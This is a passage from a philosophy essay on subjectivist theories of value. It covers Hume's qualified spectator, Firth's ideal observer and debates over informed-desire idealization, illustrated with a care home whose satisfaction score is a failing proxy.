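He answers that we correct for our position, as we do with sight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody says it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look close up. Similarly, a man may love his faithful servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books. He doesn't conclude that the servant is more admirable, since he knows he would admire Brutus far more if he were as close to him.

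To correct our feelings, we set aside our own interests and sympathize with the people who have dealings with the person we are judging. Spectators have different interests of their own, but they can agree if they all start from the interests of those people, which are the same whoever is judging. Hume gives a practical reason for doing this. If we each judged only from our own position, we would constantly contradict one another, and ourselves whenever our situation changed.

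Our feelings often don't change when we correct our judgments. Hume says that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language where the sentiments are "more stubborn and inalterable". When we say we blame a crime in ancient history as much as one in our own neighborhood, we mean the old crime would anger us as much if it were as near. So, unlike in simple subjectivism, a verdict doesn't just report the speaker's present feeling.

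On this account, the woman who admired the cruel teacher could have been mistaken even if she knew all the facts and her values were consistent. Perhaps he was charming to her and she had no child in his class. If she had looked at him from his pupils' position, she would have disliked him. She can now say that she was wrong, even if she still feels some of the old affection.

Hume is judging characters here, not outcomes. "Virtue in rags is still virtue," he writes, and a generous man in a dungeon is no less generous because he can't help anyone. So a manager could be a good man even if his home was going badly. But Hume judges a character by how it tends to affect people's pleasures and interests, and a spectator can also ask directly how a home affects those pleasures and interests.

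### The standard of taste

The spectator in the *Treatise* mainly has to be impartial, but in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) Hume requires more than impartiality. He begins with the view, which he attributes to "a species of philosophy", that all sentiment is right. This view rests on the same contrast between feelings and beliefs that he had used to argue that a passion cannot be false. It holds that only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is true, but a thousand different feelings about a poem are all right.

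Hume replies that nobody accepts this when two works are far apart in quality. Anyone who thought John Ogilby as great a poet as Milton would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Human minds are similar enough, he argues, for certain qualities to please people in general. When such a quality fails to please someone, something is usually wrong with the person's faculties or situation, which is why a man with a fever doesn't trust his own palate.

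Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a wine. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. The company laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the kinsmen would have had the better palates even if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been harder to prove.

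The key proves that there was iron and leather in the wine, but not that they made it worse. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) argues that Hume fills this gap with the rules of art, generalizations about what has pleased people in many countries and periods. Suppose a critic agrees that some quality spoils a work when it is obvious. If we then point out a fainter trace of it in a work he has praised, he has to admit that he missed something.

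Hume lists five things that make a true judge of art: delicacy, practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. A judge of care homes would need something similar. Delicacy would let her notice that residents glance at the staff before they answer a question. She would need practice in observing homes, and enough knowledge of different ones to compare them. To be free from prejudice, she would need to have no stake in the result and to look at the home from the residents' position. With good sense, she could work out how the medication, the staffing and the residents' moods are connected.

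The standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such judges. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume thinks that verdicts of taste are neither true nor false, so even the worst critic says nothing false. The bad critic's mistake is to offer other people a feeling that ignorance, haste or prejudice has distorted.

### Whether the account is circular

Many critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. In Peter Kivy's version of the charge, which Windsor quotes, good art is what good critics approve, good critics are those with the five traits, and those with the five traits are the critics who approve good art. Most of the problem comes from the trait of delicacy. If delicacy is the ability to feel beauty where it is present, we seem to need to know what is beautiful before we can tell who has delicacy.

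Jeffrey Wieand replied that this is only a problem about finding the judges, whose verdicts might make things beautiful even if we couldn't tell who they were. Windsor objects that such a standard would be useless, and that we would have no reason to believe it existed.

Windsor's own solution is the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and, two thousand years later, in Paris and London. A bad poet may be popular for a while through authority or prejudice, but foreigners and later generations will see his faults. We can therefore find good works without first deciding who the true judges are. We derive rules from those works and use the rules to test for delicacy. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing over Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is too large, and the other admits to having missed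 it. If this happens often enough, we have non-circular evidence that the first visitor has the more delicate taste.

This answers the logical charge, but the test is unreliable. Windsor notes that Caravaggio fell out of favor in the mid-seventeenth century and did not regain it until the early twentieth. Hume's second example of an absurd judgment was ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison, but few critics would now share his confidence that Addison was the greater writer.

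The test of time is even less reliable in morals. Adam Smith observed that long custom had led the ancient Greeks to accept infanticide. Homer's lasting readership is some evidence of his merit, since his readers were free to stop reading him, but a cruel practice can last for centuries because its victims have no say in whether it continues.

There is also a threat of regress. Calling a trait "good sense" already expresses approval of it, so we can ask what makes the five traits the right ones. Hume answers that having them is a matter of fact and that everybody agrees they are valuable. Windsor doubts that everybody does. Critics may also need courage, and some dance music may be best appreciated while drunk. *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* proposes choosing the traits in two stages. Psychologically healthy people say which traits they consider ideal, and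 observers with those traits then say which traits an ideal observer should have. This bases the choice on human ideals rather than independent facts about value, though someone still has to decide who counts as psychologically healthy.

### Differences that are nobody's fault

Hume accepts that even the best judges sometimes disagree, often with none of them at fault. A man may prefer Ovid's love poetry at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Some readers love simplicity and others love ornament. People respond more warmly to the customs of their own age and country. Hume calls preferences like these "innocent and unavoidable", and says there is no standard for deciding between them.

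The judges can still agree on much. Winegar (2011), in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, gives the example of judges who all think *Macbeth* and *Othello* are superb but have different favorites. Their joint verdict is a partial order that ranks both plays above most others but doesn't rank them against each other.

### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth turned the qualified spectator into an account of what moral words mean. On his analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. An ideal observer has these traits:

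- She is omniscient about non-ethical facts, such as what the residents feel and what the sedative does.
- She is omnipercipient, which means that she can vividly imagine all those facts at once.
- She is disinterested and dispassionate, so she has no stake of her own and no special love or hatred for anyone involved.
- She is consistent.
- In other respects she is a normal human being.

Firth leaves ethical facts out of the ideal observer's knowledge because the definition would be circular if she had to know what was right before she could react. He remarked that any plausible account of such an observer would be "a partial description of God", but she doesn't have to exist. We can say how she would react, just as we can say, without dropping a vase, that it would break if it fell.

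On Firth's theory, the manager who calls the sedative right and the daughter who calls it wrong are making claims about the same hypothetical reaction, so they can't both be correct. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth can explain moral disagreement for this reason. His theory ties right and wrong to the observers' mental state rather than the speaker's. Even Gibbard's coherent Caligula would be mistaken to call torture right, as long as the observers would not react to it as they do to right acts.

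Firth's theory is hard to classify as realist or anti-realist. Its standard would stay the same even if everyone alive changed their mind, which sounds like realism, but the standard still consists of attitudes, though hypothetical ones. The theory is anti-realist if cruelty is wrong because ideal observers would disapprove of it, but not if they would disapprove because they recognize that it is wrong independently of their attitudes. *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, by Ben-Moshe, defends an anti-realist version. Kawall, who also defends ideal observers, finds such theories attractive because they allow moral beliefs to be correct or incorrect without adding strange facts about value to the world.

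### Whether ideal observers would agree

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could have all of Firth's traits and still react differently. His fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona suggests how this could happen. He reported that Hopi children tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but did not find one. If he was right, a Hopi observer and one from Boston might imagine the bird's pain equally vividly and still disagree about the game. Firth's requirement that observers be otherwise normal would not exclude either of them, because both upbringings are normal.

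Firth's analysis refers to *any* ideal observer, so a single dissenter makes it false that the game is wrong. It would also be false that the game is right, since the other observer would not approve of it.

One reply is to accept this result. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, says that if ideal observers would agree about only some moral questions, only those questions have objectively correct answers. This extends Hume's blameless difference to morals. The position seems reasonable as long as the observers agree about the worst things.

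Another reply is to add traits until the observers agree. Campbell (2018) requires a spectator who is benevolent as well as informed and rational. A benevolent observer would presumably object to the birds' treatment. But if we choose benevolence because it produces the verdicts we already believe, those verdicts are the standard and the observer adds nothing. A third option is to let each speaker refer to ideal observers with her own upbringing. This removes Brandt's disagreement, but the manager and the daughter can then no longer contradict each other, because they are not talking about the same thing.

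Ben-Moshe objects that Firth's nearly divine observer is so unlike us that we can't tell how it would react or why its reactions should bind us. Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed person with no connection to either side, whom people learn to imagine by seeing themselves through others' eyes. At first this spectator may share a society's prejudices, just as a slaveholder can be scrupulously fair among other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe thinks that better information and sympathy with the people left out can gradually lead the spectator to take more people into account.

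Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans, and in 1788 he wrote that people who thought Africans lacked ordinary family affection were misinformed. He also asked his readers to imagine the terror of captives who had never seen the sea and thought their captors meant to eat them. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that Newton's religious conversion may explain part of his change of heart.

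This account assumes that morality involves impartiality, which might look circular. Ben-Moshe replies that he assumes only the limited impartiality that even slaveholders expect of one another. A slaveholder could, however, accept that much and refuse to extend it beyond other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe describes how the slaveholder might come to extend it, but does not show that refusing would be self-contradictory.

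### What a spectator can condemn in the care home

A qualified spectator would call misreport a failure because she would learn that the residents are miserable and sympathize with them. She can also condemn concealment even if the truth bears on none of Edith's desires, a case where Hume's account of false beliefs failed. She only needs to know what the manager canceled and to disapprove.

Her verdict on reshaping depends on how she sympathizes. If she shares the feelings the residents actually have, she will feel content. But she may also respond to the causes of feelings, as Hume did to the surgeon's irons. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith describes a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, unaware of his own misery. The onlooker pities him because she imagines how she would feel in his condition if she could still judge it with her present reason. Smith admits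 that it may be impossible to be in that condition and still judge it this way. As Ben-Moshe notes, Smith also thinks spectators often resent an injustice when its victims do not.

Ben-Moshe distinguishes two kinds of sympathy in Smith. A spectator can imagine herself in Edith's situation, or she can imagine being Edith in that situation. If she imagines herself sedated in the lounge, she keeps her own love of gardens and is appalled. If she imagines being Edith, with the expectations the program has taught Edith, she is content. Ben-Moshe thinks full impartiality includes the second kind of sympathy, which respects other people's perspectives. But this second kind also makes the spectator easier for the manager to satisfy. She could also sympathize with the residents of two years ago, but would then need a reason to side with them against the present ones.

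Hume offers a possible way out. He refuses to share the outlook of ancient poets who describe cruelty without blaming it, and says that sharing it would be improper. Winegar explains that this seems to contradict Hume's demand that an unprejudiced judge take up the viewpoint of a work's intended audience, since Homer's audience shared his values. Winegar argues that the role of good sense in Hume's theory resolves the apparent contradiction. So a judge may decline to see the home as its manager does. But the sedated residents' outlook is very modest rather than vicious, and Hume gives the judge no similar excuse for refusing to share it.

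The sympathetic spectator can certainly condemn the manager. Hume judges a character by its general tendency, and a willingness to drug people so that they are easier to please generally does harm, even if these residents are content. But this is a judgment of the manager, while proxy failure requires the residents' lives to have gone worse, and the spectator may be divided about that.

The case of informed contentment is most likely one of blameless difference. A thirty-year-old visitor may find the armchair dismal and an eighty-year-old may find it restful, just as younger readers tend to prefer Ovid and older readers Tacitus. Edith's daughter may dislike her mother's life only because she is younger.

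But if all qualified judges would condemn it, the residents would be making a fundamental error. Neither Hume's account of false beliefs nor Street's theory can allow for such an error, so a spectator's standard seems to cover more errors than theirs do.

It does so only by using a standard that the residents reject. No improvement that Edith recognizes would change her mind, so if she agreed that a judge's traits were improvements, she could acquire them and still like the armchair. She would then be a qualified judge, and the verdict against the armchair would no longer be unanimous. The judges can be unanimous only if they have some traits that Edith doesn't consider improvements, and she can then ask why people with those traits should decide how well her life is going. Hume expected everyone to value the same traits, and has little to say to someone who doesn't. The philosopher David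 Enoch asks more generally why anti-realists should idealize anyone's reactions at all.

The same feature is an advantage when the person in error has power over others. The minister who cares only about the published figure is mistaken if qualified spectators would disapprove of his aim, whatever he thinks of their qualifications. Overruling him for his patients' sake is less troubling than overruling Edith for her own sake.

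### Average approval and qualified judges

The care home's score measures average approval. Its owners could instead ask a few qualified judges to visit. Suppose that three judges rank four possible homes as follows, and that we know the average score each home's residents would give.

| Home | Residents' average | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively, with more falls | 7 | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
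| Safe, with fewer outings | 7.5 | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| The home two years ago | 6 | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| The sedated home | 9 | 4th | 4th | 4th |

The sedated home ranks first on the average, but all three judges rank it last. They disagree about whether the lively home or the safe one is better, so their joint verdict doesn't rank those two. The verdict is still enough to show that the home has become worse over the two years.

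Averaging tends to cancel out individual quirks. Suppose the standard is the average rating that qualified judges in general would give, and personal quirks typically move anyone's rating 2 points away from it. The average of 40 residents will then typically be off by about 0.3 points, and the average of three judges by about 1.2. But if a sedative adds 3 points to every resident's rating, their average also rises by 3 points, however many residents the home asks. In this example, the residents' average is a better guide than the judges' only if the distortion the residents share is less than about 1.1 points. Fear of the staff, a deception that all the residents believe and a program of low expectations are all shared distortions.

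A panel's verdict is also a proxy, because the standard is what fully qualified judges *would* say, and any actual panel's verdict can differ from that. Once the manager's bonus depends on three visitors, he can stage a lively afternoon for them or lobby for visitors who like quiet homes. When a poet was temporarily in fashion, Hume's remedy was to wait for the judgment of foreigners and later generations. This suggests unannounced visits by changing panels from elsewhere.

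Some philosophers have proposed using AI as the adviser. Lu (2026) reports in *Meta-ethics and AI* that many people already think language models can give useful advice on everyday moral questions. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu model such a system on Firth's observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but unlike Firth's observer it would work from the user's own principles and values. A manager who valued only the satisfaction score might therefore receive impartial, well-informed advice on how to raise it, unless the designers had limited the values the system would accept.

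## What a fully informed person would want

Edith could reject the verdict of qualified spectators because they had traits that she didn't regard as improvements. She would find it harder to reject a verdict that she herself reached after learning more. Several philosophers have defined a person's good as roughly what she would want if she were better informed. They call the step from her actual attitudes to the improved ones "idealization".

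Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being.

### Four ways of improving a person

The best-known modern versions are in Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986), David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) and Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). They have a common form:

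*X* is good for a person if and only if she would have response R to *X* in ideal conditions C.

This is a form of response-dependence in which the person herself is the one who responds. The theories specify C and R differently, and Smith's theory is about what the person has reason to do rather than what is good for her.

| | Ideal conditions (C) | Response (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | She has repeatedly and vividly considered the relevant information, at the right times | She wants *X* |
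| Railton | She has full, vivid knowledge of herself and her situation, and makes no errors in reasoning about means | She wants her actual self to want or pursue *X* |
| Lewis | She imagines *X* as fully as possible | She values *X*, meaning that she wants to want it |
| Smith | She has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and her desires fit together | She wants her actual self to do *X* |

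Brandt called his procedure for testing desires "cognitive psychotherapy". Suppose someone dislikes all dogs because one bit her as a child. If she often and vividly reminded herself how gentle most dogs are, her dislike might fade, which would show it was irrational. Brandt wanted any change to come from information alone, without praise, blame or persuasion. A desire that survives the procedure counts as rational, however odd it is.

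Railton and Smith make the improved person an adviser to her actual self, since she may not need what her actual self needs. A fully informed Edith would have no use for a guidebook to the garden, but she might want the actual Edith to have one. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, retells Smith's example of a squash player who has lost so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tried this, he might lose control and hit his opponent, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court.

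Lewis counts second-order desires because people can want something and wish they didn't, as an addict may with a drug. To find out whether she values a life without the drug, Lewis would have her imagine that life as thoroughly as she can, which doesn't require knowing every fact about it.

Smith expects all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any circumstances, while the other theories can allow people's informed desires to differ. He and Railton call themselves realists, but both tie value to what people would want, so their theories belong here.

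As with Firth's theory, whether these theories are anti-realist depends on the order of explanation. Sobel stresses that for a subjectivist, the informed desire makes the thing good rather than merely tracking its goodness.

### How informed desire makes room for error

Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together, so the marriage would not be good for her. He also supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try it. Pineapple would then be good for him although he doesn't want it.

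Hume's account covers the first case if the woman wants the marriage because she expects it to be happy. It can cover the second if Sobel already wants to eat things he enjoys, since pineapple is a means to that. But being better informed can also give someone a new desire. Edith has never sung in a choir and has no wish to. If she knew what it was like, she might want to sing for its own sake, rather than for the company or the exercise. Singing would then be good for her, even if nothing she wants now gives her a reason to start. So she can be wrong about her ends as well as her means.

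Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, says a key aim of such theories is to put some distance between a person's present attitudes and what is valuable relative to her, so that her wanting something doesn't guarantee that it is worth wanting.

Some informed desires have little to do with a person's own good. A woman who knew exactly what donating a kidney involved might want to give one to a stranger, and we would not conclude that losing the kidney was good for her. Most versions of the theory therefore count only some informed desires toward well-being, though Sobel admits that philosophers have found it hard to say which ones.

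### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that most people who hold these theories have no good reason to idealize. He compares desires with a watch:

1. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the watch's battery. The time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch shows it more reliably.
2. Suppose that the watch's reading *made* it a certain time. Whatever the watch showed would then be correct, and charging the battery would not make it more accurate.
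3. On an idealized theory, a person's responses make things good for her.
4. So the theory's defenders can't say that we should improve her responses to get a more accurate reading of what is good.

Enoch considers other ways to justify the improvement. One is that informed desires give more plausible verdicts than actual desires, as with the sweetheart. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that we could construct many theories to fit the same verdicts. A theory needs something else in its favor, or its defenders will seem to have adjusted it to match answers they already accepted on other grounds.

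Lewis suggested another justification for idealizing, which is that people already do it. When we are unsure whether a way of life would suit us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the desires that result. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that we implicitly believe in independent facts about value and treat careful imagination as a way to discover them. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, so their own view would undermine the habit they appeal to.

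*Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2024) describes an analogy Enoch uses on this point. Imagine atheists who hold that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. They point out that believers consult prophets. But believers do this because they think prophets are well placed to learn what God requires, so their practice doesn't support a theory that leaves God out.

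Enoch exempts revisionary theories from his objection. Their defenders can accept that ordinary thinking about value assumes independent facts, deny that those facts exist, and recommend a new understanding of value that preserves much of the old practice. They can still appeal to the practice of imagining options fully, because they admit that they are giving it a new basis. Sobel notes that Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Bernard Williams all offered their theories in something like this spirit. Enoch's objection therefore does not refute several of its most prominent targets.

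Enoch also thinks that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her, and Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch takes both concerns to be about people as they are rather than their better-informed counterparts. If he is right, most subjectivists face a dilemma. The concerns that motivate their theory support basing it on actual desires, but doing so gives implausible verdicts. Basing it on informed desires gives better verdicts but loses that support.

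### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream flavor someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same flavor in every trial. They can do this without knowing which flavor she will choose or having any view about which she ought to like.

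The testers assume there is an independent fact to get right, as Enoch says idealizers must, but that fact is about what each flavor tastes like to her, not about value. Similarly, there is a fact about what the marriage to the sweetheart would be like. The woman wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. On Sobel's view, she in a sense doesn't want the actual marriage at all. If wanting something makes it good for a person, it matters whether she really wants that thing.

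Sobel also denies that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and the desires they form on hearing the answer don't feel alien to them. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to what would please the child. By contrast, a theory that counted every actual desire would strangely tie a person's good even to desires she disowns, such as an addict's desire for the drug.

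In response to the suspicion that idealizers adjust their theories to get the answers they want, Sobel observes that critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. Someone rigging a theory would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

His argument supports only some of the improvements in the table. It fits Lewis's requirement of full imagination best, and it also supports Brandt and Railton's requirement of vivid information. It does not obviously support Smith's requirement that a person's desires fit together, since someone can know exactly what two options are like and still have desires that clash. Sobel mentions a broader argument that might support more of the improvements. It starts from Hume's view that the role of reason is to find out what is true, and concludes that a desire formed in the light of all the facts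 is as rational as a desire can be. Sobel sets this argument aside because Lewis and Williams did not require full information.

Information can also change a desire without revealing anything about its object. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, raises this worry about Williams's gin drinker, whom he calls Sippy. If Sippy thought hard about how easily a waiter could deceive him, he might become too frightened to drink in a bar again. He would learn nothing from this fear about what gin is like, so it is hard to see why the fear should determine his reasons. Jurjako answers that Sippy's ideal adviser need not go through this experience, and can take Sippy's desires as they are and tell him what is in the glass.

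Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his rejoinder to Sobel, he again points out that philosophers who tie value to our responses rarely count all our actual responses. They privilege some of them, and he thinks they still owe a reason for doing so. He had already asked Hubin, who counts only the desires people have for things in themselves, for such a reason.

We can ask the same question about Sobel's account. He has shown that informed desires, unlike other desires, respond to what their objects are really like. This doesn't yet show that they determine how well someone's life goes, and a person who doubts that wanting ever makes anything good won't accept that they do. But Enoch's challenge was supposed to work even if we grant the subjectivist that wanting can make things good, and once we grant that, little more argument is needed to give informed desires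 this role.

### Jurjako's colors

Jurjako defends idealization by comparing value with color. Research on vision gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that an object has its color however anyone sees it. Different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same to one person, and two people can see the same mixture differently. Hues also form a circle, in which red passes through orange to yellow and eventually back to red, while wavelengths form a line. Some philosophers therefore hold that an object is red if and only if it tends to look red to people with normal vision in normal conditions.

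Suppose a woman sees a car under an orange lamp and is inclined to call it blue. She realizes the light is unusual and waits until morning to judge. This makes sense even if she holds the response-dependent theory, because on that theory her responses in normal light settle what color the car is. The color only has to be independent of her current response, not of all responses. In the same way, a person can try to correct a desire without assuming that value is independent of everything she would ever want.

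Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, doubts that the comparison goes this far. People fairly easily gave up the idea that colors belong to objects, because little depended on it. They may be far more committed to the idea that reasons bind them regardless of what they want, and a theory that rejected this idea might abolish reasons rather than revise our understanding of them. Tanyi adds that scientists can say roughly what normal viewing conditions are, while philosophers still dispute what rationality is. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects that finding something morally desirable is not much like seeing a color. A responsible person forms a view of what is desirable by weighing many moral considerations, which seeing a color doesn't require.

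Jurjako accepts that desires vary more than color vision does. As a second defense, he denies that ordinary thinking assumes independent facts about value. He cites experiments like those Hopster reviews, in which people treat some moral disagreements as objective and others as matters of opinion. Tanyi replies that people's views on the objectivity of morality may reveal little about their commitments concerning reasons in general. That is a fair point, but Enoch is the one who needs ordinary thinking to be committed to realism, and the mixed results don't support that.

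The color comparison shows that idealizing is compatible with anti-realism. It doesn't show which conditions are ideal, and Tanyi's doubts are strongest on this point. Sobel's argument gives a reason to choose conditions in which a person knows what her options are like. Together, the comparison and Sobel's argument justify a modest idealization, in which we correct someone's picture of her options but don't otherwise make her wiser, calmer or more consistent. An anti-realist who wants to idealize further needs another argument or has to be openly revisionary. Dale Dorsey thinks that both sides have overlooked how many different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. This seems right at least about the four theories in the table, which require quite different improvements.

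### If only actual desires counted

If Enoch were right and revision were not an option, an anti-realist who based the standard on people's desires would have to use their actual desires. If every actual desire counted, the result would be close to simple subjectivism and would have the same problem with concealment.

Reitsma defends a less drastic theory. He counts only basic desires, which people don't have as means to something else. On his view, it is advisable for people to do whatever will actually satisfy those desires, even if they have no way of knowing what will. A theory like this can still explain the proxy failures that Hume's account explains. Enoch would ask why only basic desires count. Jurjako thinks Reitsma's talk of what is advisable already brings in a better-informed point of view, and sees no reason to exempt basic desires from revision.

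On Reitsma's theory, a home without a choir has not failed Edith if she has no basic desire that singing would satisfy, even if she would love to sing once she knew what it was like.

### When a proxy fails by informed desire

If Sobel is right, a proxy fails when raising it leads to an outcome that the people affected would reject if they accurately understood that outcome and the available alternatives.

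Suppose the care home has 40 residents and can afford only one kind of fruit. The manager's target is the share of residents who get the fruit they asked for. Thirty-four ask for peaches and six for pineapple, so he serves peaches and scores 85 percent. But most of the residents have never tasted pineapple. If they all tried both, 24 would prefer pineapple and 16 would prefer peaches. Serving peaches therefore gives 40 percent of the residents the fruit they would prefer if informed, and serving pineapple would have given 60 percent. The target fails because the residents' requests reflect what they happen to have eaten, even though nobody lied or was deceived and the target measures exactly what it was meant to measure.

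This standard also helps with the minister who cares only about the published figure. He might still care only about that if he could vividly imagine every patient's wait. But what is good for the patients depends on what they, not he, would want. If they would choose to wait longer to see the doctor who knows them, his target doesn't serve their good. Even then, they can't show him that he has a reason to mind unless his own informed desires give him one.

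In the misreport case, the home fails by the standard of informed desire as well as by that of actual desire. The residents already know that their days are dreary, and learning more about livelier homes would hardly make them more willing to accept their own.

Hume's account required Edith to have a false belief, or a desire that the truth bears on. The fully informed standard requires only that she would want the physiotherapy if she knew what it involved and what losing the use of her legs would be like, even if she has never thought about either. Its advantage is clearest in cases of concealment. The residents would be angry if they knew what was being hidden from them, so their contentment doesn't show that the home is good for them.

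The reshaped residents already know about the sedative and the program, but they may not be able to imagine a day without the sedative. It may work like the toothpaste in Sobel's test, dulling everything they try to picture. In that case, an accurate comparison has to include what an afternoon in the garden would be like with a clear head, and residents who could imagine this might choose it. The program is harder to correct for, because it may have changed what they want without distorting their picture of anything. Brandt's procedure might remove some of their low expectations, but he would have to call any that remained rational, because he tests whether a desire survives information, not how the person acquired it. The residents' informed selves start from the desires the program left them with. We could instead start from the desires they had before the program, but that choice would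 need its own justification.

This assumes that each resident has one informed self to consult, which the philosopher Connie Rosati and Carlsmith both doubt. Even if each does, the residents in the case of informed contentment have already tried the garden, the choir and the outings, and their informed selves would choose the armchair too. Only a theory with stronger conditions could imply that they are mistaken. If Smith is right that all fully rational people would agree, and if they would favour a livelier old age, Edith has reason to leave the armchair. But she would not count the changes that led her to agree as improvements, so she could object to her fully rational adviser just as she could to the qualified spectators.

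## When there are too many idealized selves

Theories of informed desire appeal to what the fully informed Edith would want, which assumes there is exactly one such Edith. There might be none, if nobody could take in all the lives open to her. There might also be several, if different ways of informing her would leave her wanting different things. Then there would be no single answer, based on her informed desires, to how well the home is serving her.

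### Whether one person could appreciate every life

Connie Rosati argued against full-information theories in her 1995 paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two arguments in a review with the same title.

Rosati argues that a person may not care what her ideal adviser wants. For example, a man might freely tell his friends their faults. His adviser would have to empathize with the friends to understand fully how this hurts them. But if the man himself has little empathy, he may not care about the adviser's wishes. Similarly, a woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would want her to.

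She also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Someone can compare licorice and peach ice cream because eating one doesn't change their tastes. They can't compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined obtuseness in the same way, because appreciating each life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own from which to prefer either. If Rosati is right, Sobel's comparison between idealization and a careful ice cream test works only for choices that leave the chooser much the same.

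Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that Rosati's arguments apply to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, and that Rosati might accept a theory that required her to know only what she can. That would be enough for many of Edith's choices, since she can learn what singing in a choir is like without becoming someone else. But such a theory doesn't settle how she should learn this, or what else she should learn first.

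### Greenie's ideal selves

Sobel's examples of the sweetheart and the pineapple show that information can rule out some options and add others. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that this can leave a person with several very different lives and no way to choose between them.

Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and intellectual stimulation, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She might satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also satisfy them as an eco-terrorist, if she found the operations absorbing and got on well with the other terrorists. A subjectivist can't rule out the terrorist's life by saying, as a realist can, that she has reason not to kill people whatever she wants.

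This leads to a dilemma. If a single ideal Greenie can appreciate all these lives and finds them equally attractive, her advice won't help the actual Greenie choose. If no single perspective can appreciate them all, Greenie has several ideal selves, and some of them will find each other repulsive. The terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence.

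We could try to break the tie by favoring the ideal self most like the actual Greenie. Horne doubts that this would always select just one self, because likeness might depend on how many of her values a self keeps, how strong those values are or how long she has held them. He also sees no good reason to favor her starting point, since these theories idealize because people's present attitudes are often mistaken.

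The ideal selves could also vote. Horne is fairly confident that some voting rule would produce a winner, but hardly anyone could work out how her own ideal selves would vote. Even if someone found out, the result might not move her, because the selves on the winning side could have voted for incompatible reasons. Many people become subjectivists because they want a close connection between a person's reasons and what can motivate her, and the vote would weaken that connection.

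Horne's own solution is to let the actual self choose among the ideal selves. If Greenie were aware of all her ideal selves, she would choose to be one of them, and she should do what that one would want her to do. He compares the chosen self to a trustee, who uses her own judgment to look after someone's interests and doesn't just follow instructions. People already reason a little like this when they pick a role model, or when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

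Horne argues that the actual person can have the last word, even though idealization was supposed to improve on her confused and ill-informed judgment, because all the candidates she chooses among are already informed and coherent. Greenie therefore can't go wrong about the facts by choosing one over another. She can still make a mistake later if she commits herself to the biologist's plan and then suddenly switches to banking, because her future ideal selves will be versions of a woman who has made that commitment, and they may not endorse the switch.

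Horne acknowledges that the solution depends on a definite fact about whom Greenie would choose. It is doubtful that there is such a fact. Nobody could survey all her ideal selves at once, so we would have to imagine a Greenie with extra powers who met them in some order, and the order might affect her choice. We would then need to know which way of surveying them was right.

### Values without a slot

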